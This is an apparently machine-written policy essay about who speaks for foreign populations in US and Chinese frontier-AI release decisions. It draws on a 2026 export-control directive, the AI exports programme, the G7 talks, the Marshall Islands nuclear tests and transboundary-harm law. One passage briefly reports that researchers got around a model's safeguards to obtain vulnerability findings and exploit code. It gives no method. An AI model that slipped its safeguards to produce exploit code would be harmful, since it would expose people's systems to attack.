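# Who represents foreign populations when an AI developer and its home government share interests

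## Who decides whether foreigners get a new AI model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build such models, most of them in the United States and China, and people everywhere else use them, compete with firms that use them, or are affected by how others use them. A developer must first follow the law of its home government, and people who live elsewhere have no vote there. Their own governments might speak for them, as might courts, companies or international bodies, but nobody has settled who should do so when the developer and its home government want the same thing.

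This question arises for every kind of release. A company may give a few approved partners access to a new model, sell it to the public as an online service, or publish its files as open weights, which anyone can download and run and nobody can take back. In June 2026 the US government intervened in one release, which is a useful case because the government drew the line exactly between Americans and foreigners.

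### The June 2026 directive

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released a new model in two versions. Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, including automatic filters that block requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme that lets chosen partners use Anthropic's strongest models to defend computer systems.

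Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, Anthropic received a government letter. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to suspend access to both versions for "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including its own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone but left its older models on.

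The directive used export controls, which let a government require a licence before sensitive goods or technology go abroad. American rules can also treat access by a foreigner inside the country as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier model.

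The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later traced it to a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Anthropic's own tests, in which several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit code. If that is right, the directive withheld very little that foreign attackers couldn't already get elsewhere. Almost all of this technical account comes from Anthropic. The government has mostly complained about the company's conduct. Lawrence's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) reports that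 an unnamed senior official told Fox Business the government had lost trust in Anthropic because of its "recklessness" in handling the vulnerabilities.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for some US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both versions, and Fable 5 came back worldwide the next day. The remaining Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad, had to wait while Anthropic kept negotiating.

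Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic promised to search for security risks and fix them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to contribute to standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and admitted that the filter stops more harmless programming requests too. This affects users in every country, but Anthropic made its promises to the US government: early access to new models, threat reports before publication, and a share of the company's computing power for government research. Anthropic mentions no foreign government in its account of the talks, although the UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

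Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, which probably helped foreigners by accident. American customers lost the model too, and this gave both sides a reason to hurry. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to consider mapping which of their users are foreign nationals and reviewing what those users can access. If developers learn to do this, a second directive could apply only to foreigners, and far fewer voters would have a reason to object.

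### How a US release works now

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. The White House finished the framework at the start of August but did not publish it. In between, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models under arrangements that the company and officials worked out as they went. Outsiders know about the process only from the order, that release and leaks.

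The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs US signals intelligence, decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director consults other officials and relies on a classified benchmark. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. Sources who knew the August framework told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the files to themselves, that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition.

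A developer that takes part then gives the government access to the model for up to 30 days. Under the order, this period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public sees it, though press accounts tend to call it a review before public release. In August officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the one they meant to release. The arrangement includes high-security storage and detailed access logs.

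The order has developers "collaborate with the Federal Government" in choosing partners, and the GPT-5.6 release first showed what that means in practice. On 25 June, the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy asked OpenAI to limit the launch to a small approved group. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its release. About 20 companies got access at first. Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, reported that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went further in a memo to staff quoted by Quartz (2026), saying the government was approving access customer by customer.

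By mid-July the practice had spread to standing programmes. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that the administration now had to approve the partner lists for both Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and the White House's reply that participation is voluntary. The most important question abroad is whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner, and it remains open, though the G7 countries have held talks on it. On 2 July, The News International's *White House prepares voluntary standards for advanced AI releases* (2026) carried a Financial Times report that the framework was meant to clarify who could have access. But in August the sources who talked to Axios could not tell whether any foreign government would qualify, and in October *The Many Open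 Questions* (Conner, 2026) still asked whether the framework rules out sharing models with other governments.

The last step is general release, and people disagree about who decides on it. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* on the lifting of restrictions (2026) reports that on 7 July a source described the result as a green light. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies decide the timing and scope of releases. The order supports the official on paper, since it forbids anyone to read its framework as a mandatory licence.

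Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, describes an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. In the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the June directive works as an implicit threat to every other developer. Conner points out that OpenAI agreed to the staggered release two weeks after Anthropic lost its best product overnight. The think tank opposes the administration on many other issues, and nobody has shown that the directive led OpenAI to agree. OpenAI called its decision voluntary. Both accounts could be true, since a company can have a very good reason to wait for officials without a legal duty to do so.

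This uncertainty is itself a problem for foreigners. To get a hearing, they need to know who is deciding and when, and if officials maintain that they decide nothing, there is no government decision for foreigners to be heard on.

The pattern has held since. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, first to organisations in the Daybreak programme, with paying customers to follow "in the coming days", as reported in Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A week later CBS News found the framework still unpublished, and Conner found the same in mid-October. The Commerce Department issued a new rule on foreign access on 15 November, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) concerns advanced chips and servers that foreigners use remotely, and does not cover the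 release of models. Going into December 2026, a leading American model passes through a voluntary review on unpublished terms. The government dropped its licence requirement for two models in June, but it can still use export controls to impose another.

Foreign ministries have no obvious way to take part in this process. The order names the Treasury, the NSA, the cyber defence agency, Commerce and several White House offices to design the framework. It does not name the State Department, though other agencies may join "as appropriate". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that US allies were waiting to see the rules.

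### What the company and the government both want

People who can't vote in a country might hope that its companies and government will check each other. They have less reason to hope for this when both gain from the same decision, as they often do in frontier AI.

Foreign customers fare best when an AI developer and its home government both want sales abroad. The Commerce Department's November announcement included a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". Companies want foreign sales for the revenue. Anthropic, for example, has a deal under which Tata Consultancy Services, an Indian firm, will supply Claude to 50,000 of its own staff in 56 countries. Foreign customers gain access because these interests overlap, although nobody represents them.

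Military use is different. Three days after signing the executive order, Trump issued a memorandum directing the security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals" (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). OpenAI has a contract to supply AI on the Defense Department's classified systems. The government gains a capability and the company gains a large customer. The people on whom a foreign army or intelligence service might use the model want protection, but they neither vote for that government nor buy from the company.

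The government and the developers also share an interest in staying ahead of rivals. The executive order aims for "global AI dominance", and each developer wants to beat its competitors. Hearing foreigners would take time from both, and both can cite competition with China as the reason not to do it. The August framework does not bind Chinese developers. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that it was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen, two advanced Chinese open models. A developer in Beijing and its government could share the same three interests, and people in third countries would be in the same position towards them.

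The companies' interests overlap with the government's only in part. Anthropic publicly contested the June directive the day it arrived, objecting that a narrow flaw should not lead to the recall of a product that hundreds of millions of people had. It accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it asked for a transparent statutory process grounded in technical facts. The Defense Department has also been fighting Anthropic since February, in court and in politics, over an attempt to label the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI complained about its own staggered launch, and its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) lists "global partners" among those the arrangement deprived.

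A company can sometimes speak for its foreign users, as Anthropic did in June. Its statement objected to the evidence and the procedure but did not argue that nationality was the wrong criterion. Anthropic obeyed immediately, and because it also rewrote its filter and made a list of promises, it is unclear how much its objections achieved. A company has a commercial reason to defend customers who are about to lose a service, but that reason does little for a foreigner who has never bought anything from it and is worried about what the model will do.

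### Access and protection

One of those two foreigners has an interest in access to a model on fair terms. The other, who is often the same person, has an interest in protection from harm done by the model or by someone using it.

The June directive is a clear example of the first. For eighteen days, foreign programmers who had been using Fable 5 lawfully lost access because of a suspected flaw they had nothing to do with. They needed someone to argue that the flaw did not justify the cut-off, or to get their service back.

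People abroad may need protection from a model they don't use. GPT-6 Astra is the first model that OpenAI has rated "Critical" for hacking ability on its own scale. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them, even in well-defended systems, without human direction. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, kept the strongest hacking functions for a small group of testers, and released the rest broadly. If the safeguards fail, a water utility in a country with no subscribers can still be attacked, because it runs much the same software as everyone else. Its managers had no part in judging whether the safeguards were good enough.

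Foreigners' interests in using a model and in being protected from it can conflict, because most protective measures also keep the model from some of the people they protect. Losing access doesn't always bring full protection, either. As written, the June directive would have cut off foreigners' access to Fable 5 but protected them only partially, because it left Americans free to use the model. It would not have helped a foreign company under attack from somebody in Ohio, and it would have denied that company's engineers a tool they could have used for defence.

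Foreigners who want access to a model and those who want protection from it also need a say at different times. The government restored access in under three weeks, so a person who wants access can still complain afterwards, though waiting does some harm. A stolen database or a broken power grid is harder to restore, and nobody can recall open weights. A person who wants protection therefore usually needs a say before release, which in the American process means before or during a 30-day window that only the developer and the government know about.

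### Five forms a say could take

Proposals to give foreign populations a say differ considerably in how much power they would grant. Five forms of influence recur, and the American process already gives several of them to someone, which helps in judging their value.

- Notification means telling an affected state, one whose territory or people an activity may harm, about a planned activity before the decision is taken. It carries no right to an answer. Its value for protection is practical: a state that hears of a powerful hacking model a month early can spend the month patching. For access it does little beyond giving users time to prepare for a loss, and in June even Anthropic did not get that.
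- Consultation means hearing the affected state or its public and taking account of what they say, with no duty to agree. The three American companies that commented on the draft framework had this.
- Consent means that the decision cannot go ahead without the other party's agreement. If the reports about partner lists are right, the US government now has something close to it over early access to American models. In trade the usual version is prior informed consent, a rule that nobody may export a product until the receiving state, the one where people will buy or use it, knows the risks and has agreed. Such a rule can keep a model out of a country. It cannot make a foreign company supply one, so it serves protection and leaves access where it was.
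- A seat is a place in the body that takes the decision, usually with a vote. The officials whom the NSA director must consult on the threshold have a weak form of it. A seat can serve either interest, but its worth depends on how many other seats there are and on whether the body really decides.
- Redress is a remedy after harm, such as compensation or a binding order. A person seeking it normally needs standing, the legal right to bring a case before a given court or body. The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the United States, and in this one respect it treats Americans and foreigners alike.

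The stronger forms do not necessarily include the weaker ones. A state might have a vote in an international body and still learn of a particular release from the newspapers, and someone could win compensation for a harm about which no official ever consulted her government. Requiring a state's consent also gives it less influence when the other side can go elsewhere. A state that wants a model badly, and has nothing the developer or its government needs, may be unable to use its right to refuse. It then lacks bargaining power, meaning something the deciding company or state wants and the foreign state can withhold, such as a market or a treaty signature.

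## The view that the home government should decide

Few people argue outright that Washington or Beijing should speak for the rest of the world. Officials mostly express the view through their actions. They assume that the government with legal power over a developer should weigh foreign interests along with its own, and that foreigners who disagree should object through ordinary diplomacy.

### Why a home government might do this well

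Somebody has to be able to make the developer obey, and the home government can do it in hours. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology policy, describes the June directive as an "is-informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence. The Bureau can do this without writing a general rule or waiting for comments. Fable 5 went on sale on a Tuesday and was offline by Friday night. No international body acts that fast. If the flaw had been as dangerous as officials feared, the shutdown would have protected people in Lagos as well as Ohio.

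The home government also knows things that it can't easily share. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, points out that a model like Mythos can help a hospital find holes in its software and help an attacker exploit them. Which effect is larger depends partly on who the attackers are and what they can already do. Intelligence agencies probably know more about that than anyone else, and a foreign ministry without their files would have to guess.

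Unlike a company's board, an elected government also answers to voters, who can remove it, and to Congress, which can overrule it. But this argument is weaker than it looks for AI releases, because the administration has still not published its review framework, so voters can't judge its terms, and because those voters are all American.

Speed, secrets and elections suggest that a home government can decide competently, but they give it no reason to care about people abroad. The view therefore also needs the premise that the government's own interests push it to keep allies supplied and safe. William Kimmitt, the U.S. official in charge of trade promotion, made this case for exports in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026): "America's continued global leadership in AI depends on our ability to export our AI". Safety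 abroad matters to Americans too, since their banks and suppliers share networks with foreign ones. The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models* reports that before the directive, Anthropic had let organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in power, water and healthcare, use Mythos to scan their systems. A government acting only on its own interests could still do people abroad a lot of good by allowing this kind of access.

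### The American AI exports programme

The best evidence that Washington wants foreigners to have American AI is its programme for selling it to them. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of the "full stack", meaning everything from chips and data centres to models and the applications that run on them. In October the department invited comments from "all interested parties" in a Federal Register notice (2025). Foreign companies could respond, and some did, so firms that might supply parts of the package were consulted on access. Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens were among the European firms that showed some enthusiasm, according to *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) by GPPi, a policy institute in Berlin.

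From April to June 2026, groups of companies could propose packages for export. According to GPPi, at least 51% of the hardware's value should be American, the models should come from companies that Americans own and control, and Chinese open-weight models are forbidden. A foreign "national champion" can supply the model only by special exemption and only in its home country, so the French company Mistral could lead on models in a package for France but not in one for Kenya. The groups that the Commerce Department chooses get help with financing, easier export licences and officials who will lobby foreign buyers for them.

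Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, described the U.S. push to sell AI abroad as "sharing a trusted, sovereign AI stack with the world" in Axios' *U.S. kicks off push to sell AI abroad*. Officials told Axios that buyers could keep control of their own data and infrastructure. That is a serious offer to a country that can't build a frontier model and would struggle to finance a data centre.

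Industry's response is harder to judge. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports 78 applications, but former officials had expected far more, according to a Politico report cited by GPPi. In November Commerce picked 33 groups, which will get priority in export reviews, according to Stan's *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (2026). (The department now writes "SI", for "super intelligence", instead of "AI".) Companies could apply for help with particular foreign sales from 30 November, according to Sina's Chinese news brief *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). Some countries deal with Washington directly. In November Qatar's government reached an agreement that opens the way for tens of billions of dollars' worth of American chips (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI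 Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026).

No foreign government helps choose the packages. Commerce uses no scoring system, but each applicant has to explain how its proposal advances US national interests, and the State, Defense and Energy departments help judge the proposals. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the programme could approve deals that industry would have made anyway. If so, it would add little to foreigners' access, but wouldn't reduce it.

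GPPi raises the more worrying possibility that Washington could offer the restricted parts of the stack only to countries that buy American throughout. Washington could do this because it controls both export promotion and export licences, whereas an ordinary seller's customers can go to a competitor for the part they want. Brookings' *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models* argues that the June directive wrecked the export strategy by showing every potential buyer the risk of depending on American AI. GPPi thinks the restrictions and the export strategy are more compatible, since the United States can hold back its newest models and still gain from selling the rest aggressively. GPPi's reading is worse for foreigners, who would reliably get American AI but would get the newest models only when Washington chose.

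The programme does less for protection. Every package must include cybersecurity measures, which help protect the buyer's systems. But Kimmitt wants the world's AI to rest on "American technology, standards, and values", so a country worried about what a model might do to its people would be relying on safety standards that Americans set.

### A coalition led from Washington

The heads of two leading AI laboratories, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules and standards for AI, according to two people who spoke to CNBC (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). They did so on 17 June at a closed lunch during the summit of the G7 group of rich democracies in Évian-les-Bains, France. At the time, Anthropic's two best models had been offline for five days on the orders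 of the US government.

There is a decent argument for a US-led coalition. Rules for frontier models need a state that can enforce them on the companies that build the models, and for most of those companies that state is the United States. A coalition would also give allies a regular place to object, and common standards could cover protection as well as access. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for something narrower, an international forum for testing. The lunch ended without binding commitments, so nobody has settled whether "US-led" would mean that every member gets a vote or that other countries sign on to American rules. Foreigners' influence depends almost entirely on which of these it means.

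Canada supported the proposal but didn't rely on it. Its prime minister, Mark Carney, had just said in Dublin that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", and his government had announced a plan to help middle powers build an alternative to the big developers, according to ABC News' *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Axios reported that Anthropic had already told the Commerce Department that close US allies should come first for exports. Such a coalition would start with the countries that already had the most influence in Washington.

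### Beijing's offer to poorer countries

The Chinese government defends its own leadership on different grounds, presenting AI as a public good that richer countries are hoarding. In 2024 China sponsored a United Nations resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity, which more than 140 states co-sponsored. President Xi Jinping used the phrase "public good" again in November 2025, when he promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization. The government offers training and technical aid, and Chinese companies publish open weights.

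Chinese models are more accessible than the American offer in one respect. A university in Nairobi can download a Chinese model and run it on its own machines, and no government can then switch it off. The university doesn't need a consortium or a licence for the model, and GPPi notes that Chinese open-weight models are also cheaper to deploy. Washington's exports programme exists largely because so many countries find the Chinese offer attractive.

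Countries can permanently keep only the version they have already downloaded. The company decides whether to release the next one as open weights, unless Beijing intervenes. Poorer countries have no more right to the next Chinese model than Europeans have to the next American one. They are also less protected, because a receiving state can't refuse open weights, the developer can't repair a copy whose safeguards someone has removed, and the Chinese public can't vote out a government that misjudges the risk. Beijing's case therefore rests on generosity, which also brings it influence and brings its companies users.

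### What the allies got after Évian

This view relies on diplomacy to carry foreign interests to the home government, and the summit gave allies an early chance to try. The leaders met for dinner on 15 June, three days after the directive. Representatives of several countries approached Commerce Secretary Lutnick about a "trusted partners" scheme that would give chosen countries or companies access to the most advanced American models. They argued that better models would help them build cyber-defences against rivals such as China. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* calls this an appeal in Washington's own language. That fairly describes how foreigners are represented under this view, because they have to find an American reason for what they want.

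They wanted protection, among other things. The European Union was seeking access to Mythos to study what the model could do, amid fears that it might speed up attacks on banks. A White House official replied that the president's team had "an open line of communication with our allies".

Two weeks later the government lifted the controls. Nobody has shown that the talks contributed, and Lutnick cited Anthropic's promises as the reason. The EU had a delegation in the United States at the time to work out the scope and frequency of a future technology dialogue, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, asked for partners to have a part in the process "rather than having something that gets imposed". In late June the EU and several European governments had joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies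 of chips and critical minerals. Washington wanted them to join, and they did so while it was still restricting their access to the best American models.

The phrase "trusted partner" remained in use as the label for companies on the White House's early-access list. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes membership as one of the hottest tickets in corporate America. Nobody has publicly connected the list to the idea raised at Évian.

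In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, until US officials had reviewed them. The reason given was "Because they're American companies", according to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October. This is the clearest case so far of an ally regaining something related to its protection. However, Britain regained only the access it had before, and that access still depends on the companies' goodwill and on the US government not reversing its position again.

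In November the United States and eight partners agreed to safeguard AI technologies and supply networks against risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The accord aims to keep technology away from China and doesn't promise the partners any models. By early December neither Washington nor its G7 partners had published a trusted-partner scheme for governments.

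### The Marshall Islands

Six months of talks without a disaster is a mild test. The United States faced a much harder one in the Marshall Islands, in the central Pacific, where it was both developing a dangerous technology and responsible under international law for the people exposed to it.

Between July 1946 and August 1958 the United States exploded 67 nuclear devices at or near Bikini and Enewetak, two atolls in the Marshall Islands. Their combined yield was about 108 megatons, roughly 7,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. In July 1947, after the first two tests, the islands became part of a United Nations trust territory administered by the United States. Under the trusteeship system, a state governed people who did not yet govern themselves and promised to do so for their benefit. The agreement obliged the United States to protect the islanders' health and guard them against the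 loss of their land, but also let it close areas for security reasons. Some legal theorists would like every state to act as a trustee of humanity. The United States already had a written duty of this kind to the islanders when it carried out 65 of the 67 tests.

On 1 March 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers had expected. Fallout reached the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utrik. The United States evacuated 28 of its own servicemen from a neighbouring atoll the next day and the people of Rongelap the day after that.

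On 20 April a group of Marshallese petitioned the United Nations to have the tests stopped at once. If that proved impossible, they asked that people and their belongings be moved to a safe distance before each explosion, that islanders be taught how to protect themselves, and that the Americans set money aside for anyone who had to leave home. They wrote that the people of Rongelap would have avoided much of the danger if they had known not to drink the water.

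The Trusteeship Council, the UN body that supervised trust territories, took up the petition in July. States that ran trust territories held half its seats. The United States expressed regret. The Soviet Union and India wanted the tests to end, but the majority passed a milder resolution. It recommended that the United States take the precautions the petitioners had requested if it thought more tests were necessary for world peace. A second petition in 1956 got much the same answer.

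The United States carried out 53 of its 67 tests after the islanders had asked it to stop, three of them within four weeks of the first petition's date, 17 in 1956 and 33 in 1958. Precautions improved, and no later test exposed the islanders to anything like Bravo. But the Americans had already widened the danger zone in March 1954, before the petition, and the accident itself is enough to explain the change. The tests ended in 1958 as part of a moratorium with the Soviet Union and Britain, after years of worldwide alarm about fallout. Some of that alarm came from American parents worried about milk, so by then American voters also had an interest in ending the tests.

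The compensation was late and far too small. In 1986 the United States and the newly self-governing islands brought a Compact of Free Association into force, under which Washington paid $150 million to settle all claims, "past, present and future". The settlement ended the islanders' lawsuits in American courts. A Nuclear Claims Tribunal created under the compact later awarded about $2.3 billion for damage to land on four atolls but could pay only about $3.9 million, less than 0.2 per cent. It paid roughly three quarters of its personal injury awards, which totalled a little under $100 million. The US government says it has provided more than $600 million in total help to the affected communities and regards the matter as legally closed.

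Secrecy made this worse. The United States declassified important records about the fallout in the 1990s, after the islands had settled their claims. In 2000 the Marshallese government cited the new information and asked Congress for more money, and in 2005 the State Department advised against granting the request. The home government's secret knowledge is supposed to be a reason to let it decide, but the islanders had to negotiate without that knowledge.

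The comparison is imperfect because the Cold War made American officials unusually willing to accept risks on other people's behalf, and nobody is proposing to concentrate an AI model's risks on one small population. But an American president today owes foreigners far less under the law than the United States owed the Marshallese as their trustee. The government in 1954 was elected, well informed and quick to act, and a UN body was watching it, but it kept testing because it badly wanted the bombs.

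### Which countries can press their own case

Defenders of the view can answer that the islanders had no government of their own, while America's allies have ministries, laboratories and markets that the United States wants. The Bravo test offers some support for this. Its fallout also hit the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the Lucky Dragon. The United States paid Japan, an independent ally, $2 million within a year, while the people of Rongelap waited until 1964 for Congress to vote them $950,000. Japan's standing got it money sooner, but it did not get the tests stopped.

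The Marshall Islands' later history supports the same conclusion. In 2024, after it had renegotiated the compact as an independent state with an important US missile range on its territory, Congress approved about $2.3 billion in aid over 20 years. This was general assistance rather than payment of the tribunal's awards, but it was far more than the petitioners ever received through their petitions.

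So the reply is right about Britain, Japan and probably the EU, and it may be right about rich Gulf states that can buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips. It is much less convincing for other countries. Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea joined some of the discussions at Évian as guests. Most of Africa, Latin America and South-East Asia had no representative there, and neither did the Pacific islands.

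GPPi had named Brazil and Indonesia among the markets that the exports programme would probably court. In November, however, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed a licence requirement on exports of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, because the Bureau sees a higher risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Companies headquartered in the United States can still ship chips to their own operations in those countries without a licence if they report the shipments. The rule took effect on publication, and the Bureau is taking comments for 60 days. Brazilians who want access now face both an American sales effort and an American restriction, and their government had no vote on either, though Washington may well have good grounds for suspicion.

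Protection is even harder for these countries to obtain. A government that can't offer Washington a market, a mineral or a testing laboratory has little to trade for a warning about a dangerous model. A government that does have something to trade may prefer to use its influence to get chips. Qatar's rulers, for example, can bargain for data centres, but nothing obliges them to ask how a new model might affect the migrant workers who make up most of the country's population.

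## The view that affected states should be notified and consulted first

Some lawyers and governments think governments should have a duty to warn other countries about dangerous AI models. If warnings are favours, countries with nothing to trade will rarely get them. Under this duty, a government would have to tell the countries it may harm and listen to their objections before allowing something risky. It would still make the decision itself, so the duty would constrain it much less than a veto or a shared vote would.

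States already accept a duty to notify and consult affected states about factories, dams and nuclear plants. This serves people's interest in protection but offers almost nothing to people abroad who want access to what the activity produces.

### The duty to prevent harm across a border

The United States helped create the rule as the injured party. Fumes from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests in Washington State, and in 1941 an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. It ruled that a state may not use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state.

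The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the modern version in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences", such as smoke, fallout or the treated water that Japan began releasing from Fukushima in 2023. A small chance of disaster counts as a risk, as does a large chance of lesser harm. The state where the activity takes place, called the state of origin, must take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or reduce the risk. Lawyers call this due diligence, which means taking care in proportion to the danger. A state can meet this standard and still have an accident.

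The articles also require the state of origin to assess the risk, notify the states likely to be affected, and wait up to six months for their reply before it authorises the activity. If talks fail, it may go ahead, but it must take the affected states' interests into account. It may withhold military and industrial secrets, but it must in good faith share as much information as it can.

The International Law Commission's *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (2015) lists no treaty based on its articles, so they are not binding on their own. Part of their content is still binding as customary law, which states create by following a practice and accepting it as obligatory. The leading case on what custom requires concerned two pulp mills.

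Uruguay authorised the two mills in 2003 and 2005, on its bank of the river that separates it from Argentina. A Spanish company abandoned the first site. The Finnish company Botnia built the second mill, one of the largest in the world, which has been running since November 2007. Uruguay badly wanted the investment. A treaty with Argentina required Uruguay to inform a joint river commission and the Argentine government before authorising such a project, and it didn't do so in time.

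In *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), the International Court of Justice held that general international law now requires an impact assessment when an industrial project may do significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The court left each state to decide what the assessment should contain. As Payne (2010) explains, it found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult Argentina. It did not find that the mill had broken their treaty's pollution rules, so the mill kept running, and Argentina's only remedy was the court's declaration that Uruguay had been in breach.

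Argentina had also argued that Uruguay should have consulted the people living on the Argentine bank. It relied on the Commission's articles, a set of UN environmental principles from 1987 and the Espoo Convention, a European treaty that neither country had joined. The court found that these instruments created "no legal obligation to consult the affected populations". It added that Uruguay had consulted people on both banks, so the finding did not affect the result. The finding is still a problem for anyone who hopes that international law will give foreigners themselves a voice. In this case the two governments owed the duty to each other, and people in the Argentine town across the river needed their own government to take up their complaint.

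In 2015 the same court set out the steps in order when it ruled on a road that Costa Rica had built along its border with Nicaragua. A state must first check for a risk of significant harm abroad. If there is one, the state must assess it, and if the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour where that is necessary to work out precautions.

This custom formally binds the United States and China too, but a country would struggle to find a court to enforce it against either, because neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The two governments could also argue that the custom doesn't cover software. In 2021 the United States told a UN expert group that it had not found enough state practice to make due diligence a general legal obligation in cyberspace. Several European governments disagree. Anyone who wants to base a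 duty to notify foreigners about AI models on existing law first has to show that the custom applies to software.

### The Espoo procedure

The most detailed version of the duty is in the United Nations' *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (1991), usually called the Espoo Convention. ECOLEX's record of the treaty lists Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and most of Europe among the parties. The United States and Russia signed but never ratified it, so it does not bind them. China is not a party and can't join yet. According to statements that the Council of the European Union compiled in 2026, countries outside the region of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe have to wait until Britain and Armenia ratify an amendment.

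The procedure starts with screening. Article 2 applies to a list of activities, which had 17 kinds in the original text, including nuclear power stations, refineries, large dams and motorways. If a listed project is "likely to cause a significant adverse transboundary impact", the state of origin has to start the procedure. The state of origin makes that judgement itself, and the rest of the procedure depends on it. Two states can also agree to treat an unlisted activity as if it were on the list.

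Article 3 requires the state of origin to notify any state it thinks may be harmed, "as early as possible" and no later than it tells its own public. The notice describes the project, what is known about its effects abroad, the kind of decision to be made and the time allowed for a reply. A state that doesn't answer drops out of the procedure. A state that should have been notified but wasn't can demand information, and if the two governments disagree about the likely harm, either can take the question to a commission of three experts. Each side picks one expert, and those two pick the third. The commission has two months to give an advisory opinion, with an extension of up to two more. Romania used this procedure to challenge a canal that Ukraine was digging in the Danube delta, and in 2006 the commission agreed that significant harm was likely.

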